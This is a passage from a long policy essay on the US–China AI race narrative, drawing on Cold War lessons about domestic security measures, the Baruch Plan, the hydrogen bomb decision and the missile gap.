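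The estimates of the lag differ partly because they cover different skills. Companies can also tune models to do well on familiar tests, which may be one reason the gap looks wider in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks. Wang gives no method for his figure, though it matches the one David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In the spring, Graylin put the gap at only two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. Any estimate from three to nine months is defensible, and nobody has produced good evidence that China leads in the most capable general models.

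America's largest advantage is in compute, and Wang thinks it is still growing. Chinese developers complain openly about having too little. Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reports that when the Shanghai company MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, which has little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

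China has a real advantage in electricity, but the capacity it has added overstates how much that advantage helps it in AI. About 80 per cent of the capacity added in 2025 was solar and wind, according to Chan, and these produce well below their rated power most of the time. Most of the electricity also goes to uses other than AI. Chan cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts. China has added about 40 times that in capacity since 2020, far more than its data centres could use without many more chips. Still, a Chinese company that has the chips is unlikely to have to wait for power, whereas American companies increasingly do.

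China may already lead one part of the AI market by volume of use. OhmyNews reports that in one week of October 2026, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek processed 35.1 per cent of the text handled by the 20 most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American models still earned more money. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they probably favour cheap models more than most buyers do.

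Better figures on the gap would not necessarily settle how fast the United States should go. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would let the country feel comfortable slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". Qian argues that Americans keep mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and Chinese resources for useful capabilities. If no lead is ever large enough, evidence about the gap can only push policy towards going faster.

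### How companies have used the race narrative

*When the chips are down* (2026), by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the story of an AI race with China developed. It argues that technology companies have used that story to win contracts and subsidies and to resist regulation. Transformer published much of the paper's evidence.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. He warned that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave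 American companies behind Chinese ones.

Military suppliers made a similar argument. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data.

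Companies have also cited China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. At least one of them must be wrong about what the race requires, and each favours a policy that suits its business.

This evidence shows convincingly that the story has been useful to the people telling it, but less convincingly that it changed what the government did. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway, since the technology was improving fast, and some opponents of SB 1047 had other objections. Transformer has an interest too. It discloses that its main funder also backed some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's policy towards Chinese AI.

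Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues mostly agree, though they think some of those actors believe what they say. However, R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, describes the race as largely an after-the-fact rationalisation of policy in the United States but "more baked into the dynamic in China" in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). Chinese leaders can strongly want to beat the United States without wanting to build AGI first.

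### Could China's aims change, or be hidden?

The companies' interests do not make them wrong about China, and there are two serious ways in which the present evidence could mislead.

China's aims might be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, about the dangers of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. The article warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Chinese companies have begun to describe the same process as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". A government that takes the possibility seriously could become more cautious or move faster. The *Qiushi*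 article did not call for slowing down, but its warning about extinction is hard to read as a plan to reach an intelligence explosion first.

American policy could push China to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to do so if the narrative of an AI race takes hold. Transformer describes a small example of how this might happen. In July 2025, a few days before an AI conference opened in Shanghai, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for global dominance. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety measures.

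China might also be hiding its best models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China quite possibly has very good private models, and that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. Outsiders can't rule this out, because every comparison above relies on models they can test. But a secret programme to build AGI would need enormous numbers of chips, and China's companies are short of them. A small secret lead in hacking software is much more plausible than a secret lead in everything.

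China's AI could be dangerous even without a race to AGI. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Party treats advanced AI as a tool for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. Chan does not think policymakers are pursuing AGI, but agrees that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. That justifies American work on military AI and network security, but does much less to justify putting chatbots in schools quickly.

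### How ChatGPT alarmed Beijing

The race looks different again from the Chinese side. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 raised the two fears Zeng describes, of losing ground to the United States and of losing ideological control at home.

These fears called for conflicting policies. China had to help its companies build better models so it could catch up, but it also had to restrict what those models could do so they wouldn't threaten the regime. The government promoted domestic AI while writing rules for it, and Chinese companies now have to submit their models to official review before releasing them to the public, according to Graylin.

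The next alarm came in the United States in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. Sacks said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own. Zeng describes this as the start of a more intense phase of competition.

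This is a security dilemma with some unusual features. OpenAI had released a consumer product, and nothing suggests that it meant to threaten the Chinese state. Graylin writes that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous. So private companies' releases alarmed governments, which treated them as moves by a rival state. China's fear for its own regime also had no American equivalent. Even if Washington had promised never to use AI against China's armed forces, Beijing would still have worried about what its citizens might read.

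Beijing then added AI rules because it feared the technology's effects at home, while fear of China led Washington to remove rules. China does have safety rules, so it is a mistake to argue that the United States cannot adopt them because China has none. However, most of the Chinese rules that Zeng studied protect the Party as much as the public.

### Does autocracy help?

Much of the anxiety about China comes from a belief that an authoritarian government has a natural advantage in AI. Schneier described a version of this belief in which China can collect whatever data it likes and open societies cannot. Wang's version is about building. He calls China an "engineering state", which can concentrate resources on enormous tasks, and the United States a "lawyerly society", in which many people can object. Candidates who opposed data centres won races for senator or governor in several states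 in November 2026, including Texas and Ohio. Wang says no data centre in China goes short of power. He also cites a survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, although people in an authoritarian country may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

Wang used to think that the engineering state was better placed to win in the long run, but he has changed his mind. China's shortage of compute is getting worse, and Beijing adds to it by restricting purchases of Nvidia's chips so that companies will buy Chinese ones. The heads of China's AI companies also know that the state can turn on them, as it did on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020. Other prominent entrepreneurs have been cautious since. The United States has a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and China has none. American companies use their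 revenue to hire talented researchers from around the world, including many from China.

Censorship may be a further handicap. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* describes how the Party's ideological controls still apply to Chinese models used abroad, even those that anyone can download. The licence for Tencent's Hunyuan model, for example, forbids uses that disrespect other countries' moral standards, in wording close to that of a Chinese law on AI-generated content. A model that avoids subjects the Party dislikes is clearly worse for a historian or a journalist, but it is harder to show that it is worse at mathematics or programming. Chinese models trail by only a few months with about a seventh of the compute, so censorship can't be reducing their general ability very much.

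Distrust may drive some customers away from Chinese AI companies, but low prices often outweigh it. Edelman told Brookings that European governments worry about depending on Chinese technology. He also said that some American companies are privately uncomfortable running Chinese open models but use them anyway, because the models cost 5 per cent as much as American ones.

Censorship does not cripple Chinese AI, but it has contributed little to China's successes, which come from abundant electricity, engineers who learned to manage with fewer chips, and fierce competition between companies. Graylin attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models to this competition and not to a state plan. Alibaba released Qwen's parameters to sell cloud computing, and DeepSeek released its own to attract researchers. Any democracy could copy these methods without surveillance or censorship.

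Building quickly is the hardest case, because an authoritarian government can ignore people who don't want a data centre nearby. The United States could gain some of that speed by other means. Chan recommends faster permits and more resources for connecting new power plants to the grid, and Wang thinks AI companies should build less obtrusive data centres and do more to persuade the public. Overriding local objections would be quicker, but it would also be a step towards the Chinese way of governing.

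Surveillance is different. Police contracts probably help Chinese companies make better facial recognition, but that is mainly useful for surveillance itself. There is little sign that watching citizens has helped China build better general-purpose models or cheaper robots. In the earlier example's terms, an American government that copied Chinese surveillance to keep up in AI would accept a large *c* for a *g* close to zero.

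## Did the Cold War make the United States more like the Soviet Union?

The Cold War is the best-documented case of a democracy competing for decades with a dictatorship, and some Americans worried from the start about what the competition would do to their own country. On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a cable on Soviet conduct, now known as *The Long Telegram* (Kennan 1946). He ended it by urging Americans to keep their own methods and idea of society. He wrote that the greatest danger in coping with Soviet communism was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping."

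Kennan's advice was strategic as well as moral. He thought communism fed on "diseased tissue", so anything that improved American morale and solved problems at home counted as a victory over Moscow. Bellafiore argues that a country gains security by accepting harm to its own society, but Kennan thought that accepting such harm gave the country's rival what it wanted.

But Kennan's telegram could also feed the fear he warned about in it. He predicted that Moscow would set poor against rich and black against white, and an official who believed this could suspect a Soviet hand in any strike or civil rights campaign. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kennan wrote in his memoirs that he looked back on the telegram's language "with horrified amusement", and that much of it read like a primer from an alarmed congressional committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the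 Long Telegram* adds that he thought the Truman administration made containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion, more militaristic than he had intended.

### Why rivals might grow alike

Five years before the telegram, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, described a society reorganised around permanent military danger and run by "specialists on violence". He reasoned that once aircraft could kill civilians at home, everyone would share the soldier's danger and the whole nation would become a single military enterprise. Its rulers would then judge every social change by what it added to fighting power. The soldiers in charge would need factory workers to cooperate, so they would learn management and public relations.

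Lasswell expected such rulers to replace elections with plebiscites, suppress rival parties and abolish legislatures, while still talking about democracy. Everyone would have a duty to work, and those who refused would have to "obey or die". War scares would persuade people to go without consumer goods. He called this outcome probable but not inevitable, and named Japan, Germany, Russia and the United States as places where it might appear.

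Kenneth Waltz proposed a different mechanism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a founding text of the modern realist school. He argued that states copy their successful rivals because those that fall behind suffer for it. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers imitated its general staff. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz attributes to their distance from the competition. His theory predicts that rivals will adopt similar weapons and strategies. It gives much less basis for predicting whether they will treat their citizens alike, since a government could copy a rival's weapons without copying how it polices its people.

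States under the same military pressure may also build similar institutions without copying each other. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that armies cost money, so European kings who wanted to survive had to build tax systems, bureaucracies and means of conscription.

Convergence theory, popular among economists in the 1960s, depends very little on rivalry. *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?* (1961), by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, was an early statement of it. The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith based his version on technology. He argued that complex industry requires long-range planning by professional managers, whoever owns the factories, so capitalist countries would plan more and socialist ones would give their enterprises more freedom until they met somewhere in the middle. Time's *Convergence* listed signs of this on both sides: the United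 States had accepted welfare programmes and heavy regulation, its big corporations resembled branches of government, and Soviet planners were offering managers incentives. Critics thought the likeness was superficial.

The theory's prediction that the two systems would meet in the middle proved wrong. Zweynert's *Shestidesyatniki Economics, the Idea of Convergence, and Perestroika* traces the theory's history in the Soviet Union. A leading Soviet economics journal denounced it as pseudoscientific in 1963, but economists at a Moscow research institute kept it in circulation by publishing criticisms of it. It later inspired the advisers behind perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to reform the Soviet economy in the late 1980s. Perestroika failed, and by then Western governments were moving towards freer markets.

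The theory is still a useful reminder that rivalry does not cause every resemblance. Welfare states and corporations grew during the Cold War in the United States and many other Western countries, for reasons that had little to do with the Soviet Union.

### Loyalty and atomic secrecy

The hunt for communists in the late 1940s and 1950s is the clearest candidate for a resemblance that the rivalry helped to cause. In March 1947 President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which told government departments to set up loyalty boards and dismiss anyone they had "reasonable grounds" to think disloyal. Storrs (2015), in *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare*, describes how the programme worked. The attorney general published a list of subversive organisations. Millions of federal employees swore that they belonged to none of them and explained any connections to them. The Federal Bureau of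 Investigation (FBI) checked names against its files and hired another 7,000 agents. State governments, universities and private employers then set up their own loyalty tests.

The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* gives totals for the following decade:

- more than 5 million loyalty questionnaires
- 25,000 in-depth investigations
- 2,700 dismissals
- 12,000 resignations
- no spies found

About 0.3 per cent of those who filled in the forms lost their jobs or resigned. The effect on everyone else is harder to measure. Investigators could treat supporting left-wing causes, or even socialising with people of other races, as grounds for suspicion, so cautious employees had reason to avoid both.

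Milestone Documents' *George Kennan* presents these purges as the mirroring Kennan had warned about. Loyalty boards, like Soviet officials, punished people for their associations. But the likeness was limited. Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions, while the United States, as Storrs notes, had no gulags. Some people went to prison, and the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in an espionage case, but the usual penalty was long unemployment.

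The Cold War was only part of the cause of the anti-communist scare. By 1921, 35 states had laws against sedition or radical labour organising, and by 1936, 21 required loyalty oaths from teachers. The House of Representatives created its committee on "un-American activities" in 1938, when conservatives were attacking Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal as communist. Truman formalised the federal loyalty programme after Republicans made large gains in the 1946 elections by campaigning against communism. Britain faced the same adversary and also had Soviet spies, but it had no comparable scare.

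Soviet espionage was a real threat. Records opened in the 1990s show that more than 300 American communists passed information to the Soviet Union, including some who worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Most of this happened during the Second World War, before the loyalty programme existed. The government had good reason to check the people who worked on the bomb, but much less reason to question millions of other employees about their friends.

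Nuclear secrecy came closer to Soviet practice. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called "restricted data" for all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This information was automatically secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was safe to publish. A person who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Contractors could not give anyone access to it until the FBI had reported on that person's character, associations and loyalty.

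The act also put the nuclear industry under state control, through something close to a Soviet ministry. The commission took ownership of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, and of the plants that made it. Nobody else could build or run a reactor without a licence. The commission could also requisition uranium ore and send inspectors onto private land without the owner's consent.

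Even so, the act contained protections that no Soviet ministry had to respect. The government had to pay fair compensation for what it took, a death sentence required a jury's recommendation, and prosecutions needed the attorney general's express direction. *Security Classification of Information* describes the act's restrictions as a continuation of the controls the army had imposed on the Manhattan Project during the war against Germany and Japan, so Congress did not copy them from Moscow.

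### What the government hid

Other programmes had no public legal basis, and most Americans learned of them only decades later. In 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho published its findings on the intelligence agencies. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI had run COINTELPRO, a secret effort to disrupt the Communist Party and later civil rights groups, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies.

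These programmes resembled Soviet methods more than the loyalty boards did, since the Soviet secret police also read people's letters and tried to break up groups they disliked. COINTELPRO shows how a power justified by a foreign enemy can be extended to other people, since most of its later targets had little or no connection with the Soviet Union.

Secrecy also hid medical experiments. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost certainly without telling them what it was. The doctors wanted to learn how the body excretes plutonium so they could protect bomb workers. A presidential committee reported in 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people from 1944 to 1974. Many used tiny doses and were probably harmless, and not all were secret.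 But the committee found a 1947 memorandum in which a commission official ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, so rules written to keep information from Moscow also kept it from the patients.

In his farewell address of 17 January 1961, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, President Dwight Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by what he called the military-industrial complex, the combination of a huge military establishment and a large arms industry. He also warned that a scientific and technological elite might capture public policy. Eisenhower, a former general, had added to the danger himself by helping to build the system he described and, in 1953, by extending the power to dismiss employees on security grounds to the whole civil service.

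### Friedberg's reply

When Eisenhower left office, the United States was still a long way from Lasswell's garrison state. It had competitive elections, a working Congress and plenty of consumer goods. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg 2000) examines why the country did not become one.

Friedberg examines how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and the industries that support defence between 1945 and about 1961. In each area, influential people proposed a more powerful central state than the country ended up with. Truman, for example, wanted universal military training for young men, but Congress never put it into effect. According to Friedberg, the main obstacles to these plans were the Constitution's division of power, which gave opponents many chances to block them, and Americans' widespread distrust of central government. Some of the highest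 officials shared this distrust and restrained themselves.

*Fortress America*, a review by the historian Victor Davis Hanson in the Washington Examiner, gives some of the figures. Defence spending in the 1950s and 1960s mostly stayed below 10 per cent of gross national product, although it reached about 14 per cent during the Korean War. The share of eligible young men drafted fell from 6 per cent in 1953 to under 0.5 per cent in 1960. The government bought more of its weapons from private companies than ever before, and had universities and private laboratories compete for research contracts. Local opposition defeated plans to scatter factories around the country so they would survive an attack.

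The Soviet state owned almost all industry and planned its output. Outsiders had to estimate Soviet military spending because the published budget hid most of it. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, to between 11 and 13 per cent of Soviet GNP, when the United States was spending about 5 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the size of the two economies, since a country with an economy half as large as its rival's has to spend twice the share to match it, whatever its ideology. The Soviet Union carried a heavier burden, but the figures do not prove that distrust of government kept American spending low.

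Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, offered a competing explanation. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that even a weak government can build a formidable military force with them, without drafting millions of men or running the economy. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and kept its huge army and planned economy, so the weapons did not make a small state inevitable. They may still have made one possible. Distrust of government might have given way if the United States had needed to match the Soviet army soldier for soldier.

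Scholars also disagree about what to compare the Cold War state with. In *A Cross of Iron*, the historian Michael Hogan compares it with what Americans might have had without the rivalry. He finds higher taxes, persistent deficits, less money for housing and schools, more military influence over civilian life and a more powerful presidency. Friedberg accepts that the state grew, but compares it with what many officials thought survival required. Each is right given his comparison. The Cold War created pressure for a stronger state, and American institutions held back much of its growth.

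Some of Friedberg's readers claim more than he does. Domin (2002) writes that the United States outlived the Soviet empire because its government "did not limit or infringe upon" its citizens' political, personal and economic freedoms. The loyalty programme alone makes that false. Friedberg's book is about how the state raised armies and bought weapons, and he says he is not mainly concerned with the Cold War's effects on law, education or culture. The book therefore can't show that citizens were free to join organisations the government considered disloyal.

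Distrust of government may even have made the Red Scare worse. Storrs argues that Britain's disciplined parties and strong civil service made it harder to exploit fear of communists, and that the United States lacked both. Many of the Americans who most disliked a powerful federal government also wanted to hunt for subversives in its agencies. Distrust of government helped limit taxes and conscription, but it gave much less protection to government clerks with left-wing friends.

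Friedberg also argues that restraint helped the United States win. In his account, avoiding the worst excesses of central control kept the economy inventive and the public willing to continue the contest. This is plausible, though he says only that domestic limits "appear" to have contributed to the outcome. The Soviet planned economy had serious faults apart from its military burden, and one contest between two countries is not enough to separate the causes. But if he is even partly right, some of the restraint that protects citizens does not weaken a country's competitive position. In the terms of the earlier example, a government could reduce *c*, the harm at home, without suffering more of *L*, the loss from falling behind.

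### How long the reversals took

Americans eventually reversed or limited much of what the Cold War had added.

| Change | Began | What ended or limited it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty dismissals throughout the civil service | 1947 | The Supreme Court largely confined summary security dismissals to sensitive jobs in 1956 | 9 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | The FBI closed it in 1971, after burglars sent stolen files to newspapers | 15 |
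| CIA mail opening | 1953 | The CIA stopped in 1973, when the chief postal inspector threatened to withdraw cooperation | 20 |
| Peacetime conscription | 1948 | Congress and President Nixon let it lapse in 1973 | 25 |
| Secret collection of telegrams | 1945 | The NSA stopped in 1975, as the Senate investigated | 30 |
| Concealment of the plutonium injections | 1945 | A newspaper named patients in 1993, and President Clinton apologised in 1995 | 50 |
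| Restricted data | 1946 | Congress loosened the rules in 1954 but kept the category | Still in force |

Courts, Congress and the press all helped correct abuses, but none was reliable while fear was high. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. It did not narrow the law against such advocacy until 1957, after the Korean War had ended and the Senate had censured Joseph McCarthy, the senator for whom McCarthyism is named. Congress later exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, but its own committees had run many of the loyalty hearings. Newspapers published the stolen FBI files, but they had earlier put McCarthy's accusations in their headlines. Judges, politicians and editors are subject to the same fears as everyone else, so it is risky to adopt a dangerous power on the assumption that they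 will soon correct any abuse.

Secrecy slowed correction further. The loyalty programme was public, so a dismissed food and drug inspector could take his case to the Supreme Court, but people could not sue over letters they did not know the CIA had opened. The hidden programmes in the table lasted between 15 and 50 years, and exposure sometimes depended on luck. The burglars who broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 did not know what they would find. A congressional subcommittee described many of the radiation experiments in 1986, but few people paid attention until a reporter in Albuquerque identified some of the patients, most of whom had died by then.

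Even so, the United States could reverse such changes, which was its most important difference from the Soviet Union. Soviet citizens could not appeal to an independent court or send stolen files to an independent newspaper. In 1978, following the Church committee's work, Congress required the government to get warrants from a special court for most wiretaps in foreign intelligence cases inside the United States. Reform of this kind needs a press and a legislature that the government cannot silence, so a democracy that weakens them in order to compete also weakens its ability to undo other mistakes.

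The rules on nuclear secrecy have lasted longest. Congress let private companies build reactors in 1954 and removed the death penalty for leaking restricted data in 1969, but restricted data is still a legal category more than three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. The rules have lasted partly because a bomb design would still be useful to a hostile government or a terrorist group, whereas the list of subversive organisations lost its purpose when Americans stopped fearing the groups on it.

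## What do the nuclear arms race and the ban on biological weapons show?

The Cold War changed American society. Whether competing with the Soviet Union was worth those changes depends partly on how much safer it made the United States. American leaders repeatedly had to decide whether to build a weapon, or give one up, without knowing what an adversary was doing. Archives and defectors have since revealed much of what they didn't know. They had overestimated Germany's atomic research and the Soviet Union's missiles, and badly underestimated Soviet work on biological weapons.

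### The race against a German bomb

In 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Physicists soon saw that it might make a bomb possible, and several who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists, a large chemical industry and, after it occupied Czechoslovakia, uranium mines.

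In 1942 the United States launched the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In the same year the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German research continued only on a small scale. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg captured papers that showed how far behind the Germans were. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had managed in Chicago in 1942.

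The news hardly slowed the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because his reason for joining no longer applied. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan, which was far from building one of its own.

Starting the Manhattan Project still looks sensible, given what Roosevelt could know. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a large effort. But the project continued after its original justification was gone. A government that enters a race out of fear has good reason to keep checking whether its rival is racing, and to decide early what it will do if it finds that the rival isn't.

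The project also helped the next rival, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not keep competitors far behind. He therefore warns AI developers against putting off safety research until powerful AI is close, since the leader would have little time for it.

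### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew that others would eventually build them. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own and run every dangerous nuclear facility, from uranium mines to reactors, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. Baruch added the condition that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

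The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the Americans still had bombs, but under the Soviet proposal the Americans would have had to disarm without knowing whether the Soviets were building bombs in secret. In July the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the American plan as a whole and in its separate parts.

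R. Gordon Arneson, who worked on the American delegation, said in Johnson's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990) that the veto clause was a blunder, because the Soviets could attack it and many people then assumed it was their only objection. Baruch conceded about 15 years later that a critic of the clause had been right. But Arneson did not think the clause changed the outcome, because Moscow would not accept anything that opened its territory to inspectors. He recalled that Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, explained in his memoirs that inspection would have revealed how weak the country was.

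The Americans were right to suspect Stalin. In August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later, sooner than most American analysts expected. The Soviets had grounds for suspicion too. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in the other side's lead. A fairer plan might still have failed, since Stalin probably wanted the bomb whatever the terms. But even a leader who wanted to accept this plan would have found it hard to do so.

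### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led American officials to consider a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the government's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. None of the eight members at the meeting supported an all-out programme to build it. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

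Their objection was partly moral. Builders could make a hydrogen bomb as powerful as they liked by adding more cheap fuel, so its main use would be to destroy whole cities and regions. Six members wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They also rejected the argument that the United States should build one because the Russians might. They wrote that American work on the bomb would not deter the Russians, and that if the Russians used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

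Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but preferred a conditional renunciation, in which the United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. The Baruch Plan had failed over inspections, but this pledge needed no inspectors, because a country would have to test its bomb to be confident that it worked, and other countries would probably detect the test.

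The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) reported to President Truman that the commissioners were three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean, in the minority, wrote that renouncing it would give the Soviets a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and go ahead if that failed. Henry Smyth, in the majority, pointed out that a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. In a separate letter to Truman (Atomic Archive, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*), Strauss observed that scientists had described the atomic bomb, too, as superlatively destructive before the United States built it.

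Truman met his advisers on 31 January 1950 for only a few minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When told they could, he decided that the United States had no choice. Arms Control Wonk (2011) attributes his decision to uncertainty about whether Stalin would show similar restraint. In his public statement, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he said it was his responsibility to see that the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor." His government never tried the secret approach to Moscow.

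Truman was right about Stalin. Soviet physicists were already working on fusion weapons, and Andrei Sakharov, who designed some of them, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But it does not follow that restraint would have been dangerous. Herbert York, who had been the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, made the argument in the 1970s, and the historian Alex Wellerstein retells it on the blog Restricted Data. York used the actual dates of the tests:

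| Date | Country | Test | Explosive power, in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | First true hydrogen bomb, too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 million |
| November 1952 | United States | Largest bomb without fusion | 500,000 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Bomb with some fusion | 400,000 |
| March 1954 | United States | Hydrogen bomb light enough for an aircraft | 15 million |
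| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | Over 1 million |

York thought that if the United States had waited until the Soviet test of 1953 before hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb, it would have had one by 1955 or 1956. In the worst plausible case, he thought, the two countries would have built one at about the same time. More probably the Americans would still have been first, because the Soviets would not have been spurred on by knowing that such a bomb worked. In 1955 the United States also had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200.

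The American test may even have shown Soviet scientists how to do it. In a 1990 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argue that the fallout may have revealed the essential secret, which was to compress the fuel strongly. British scientists did learn this from the fallout of the Soviet test in 1955. Soviet scientists later claimed that they had bungled their own analysis of the American fallout, so it remains unsettled whether they learned the secret that way.

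Wellerstein acknowledges a weakness in York's argument. American scientists found the key design in 1951 while working on Truman's programme, and might have taken longer without it. Still, the debate of 1949 had put too little weight on waiting and watching. Waiting would have been fairly safe because the United States had another weapon that deterred an attack, could detect a Soviet test, and could probably catch up in two or three years. A country facing a new technology today could ask whether it has the same three advantages.

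### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more of them than the United States.

The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959) forecast how many Soviet missiles would be ready on launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, giving higher figures for the later years. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the forecasts sharply after analysts received much better information.

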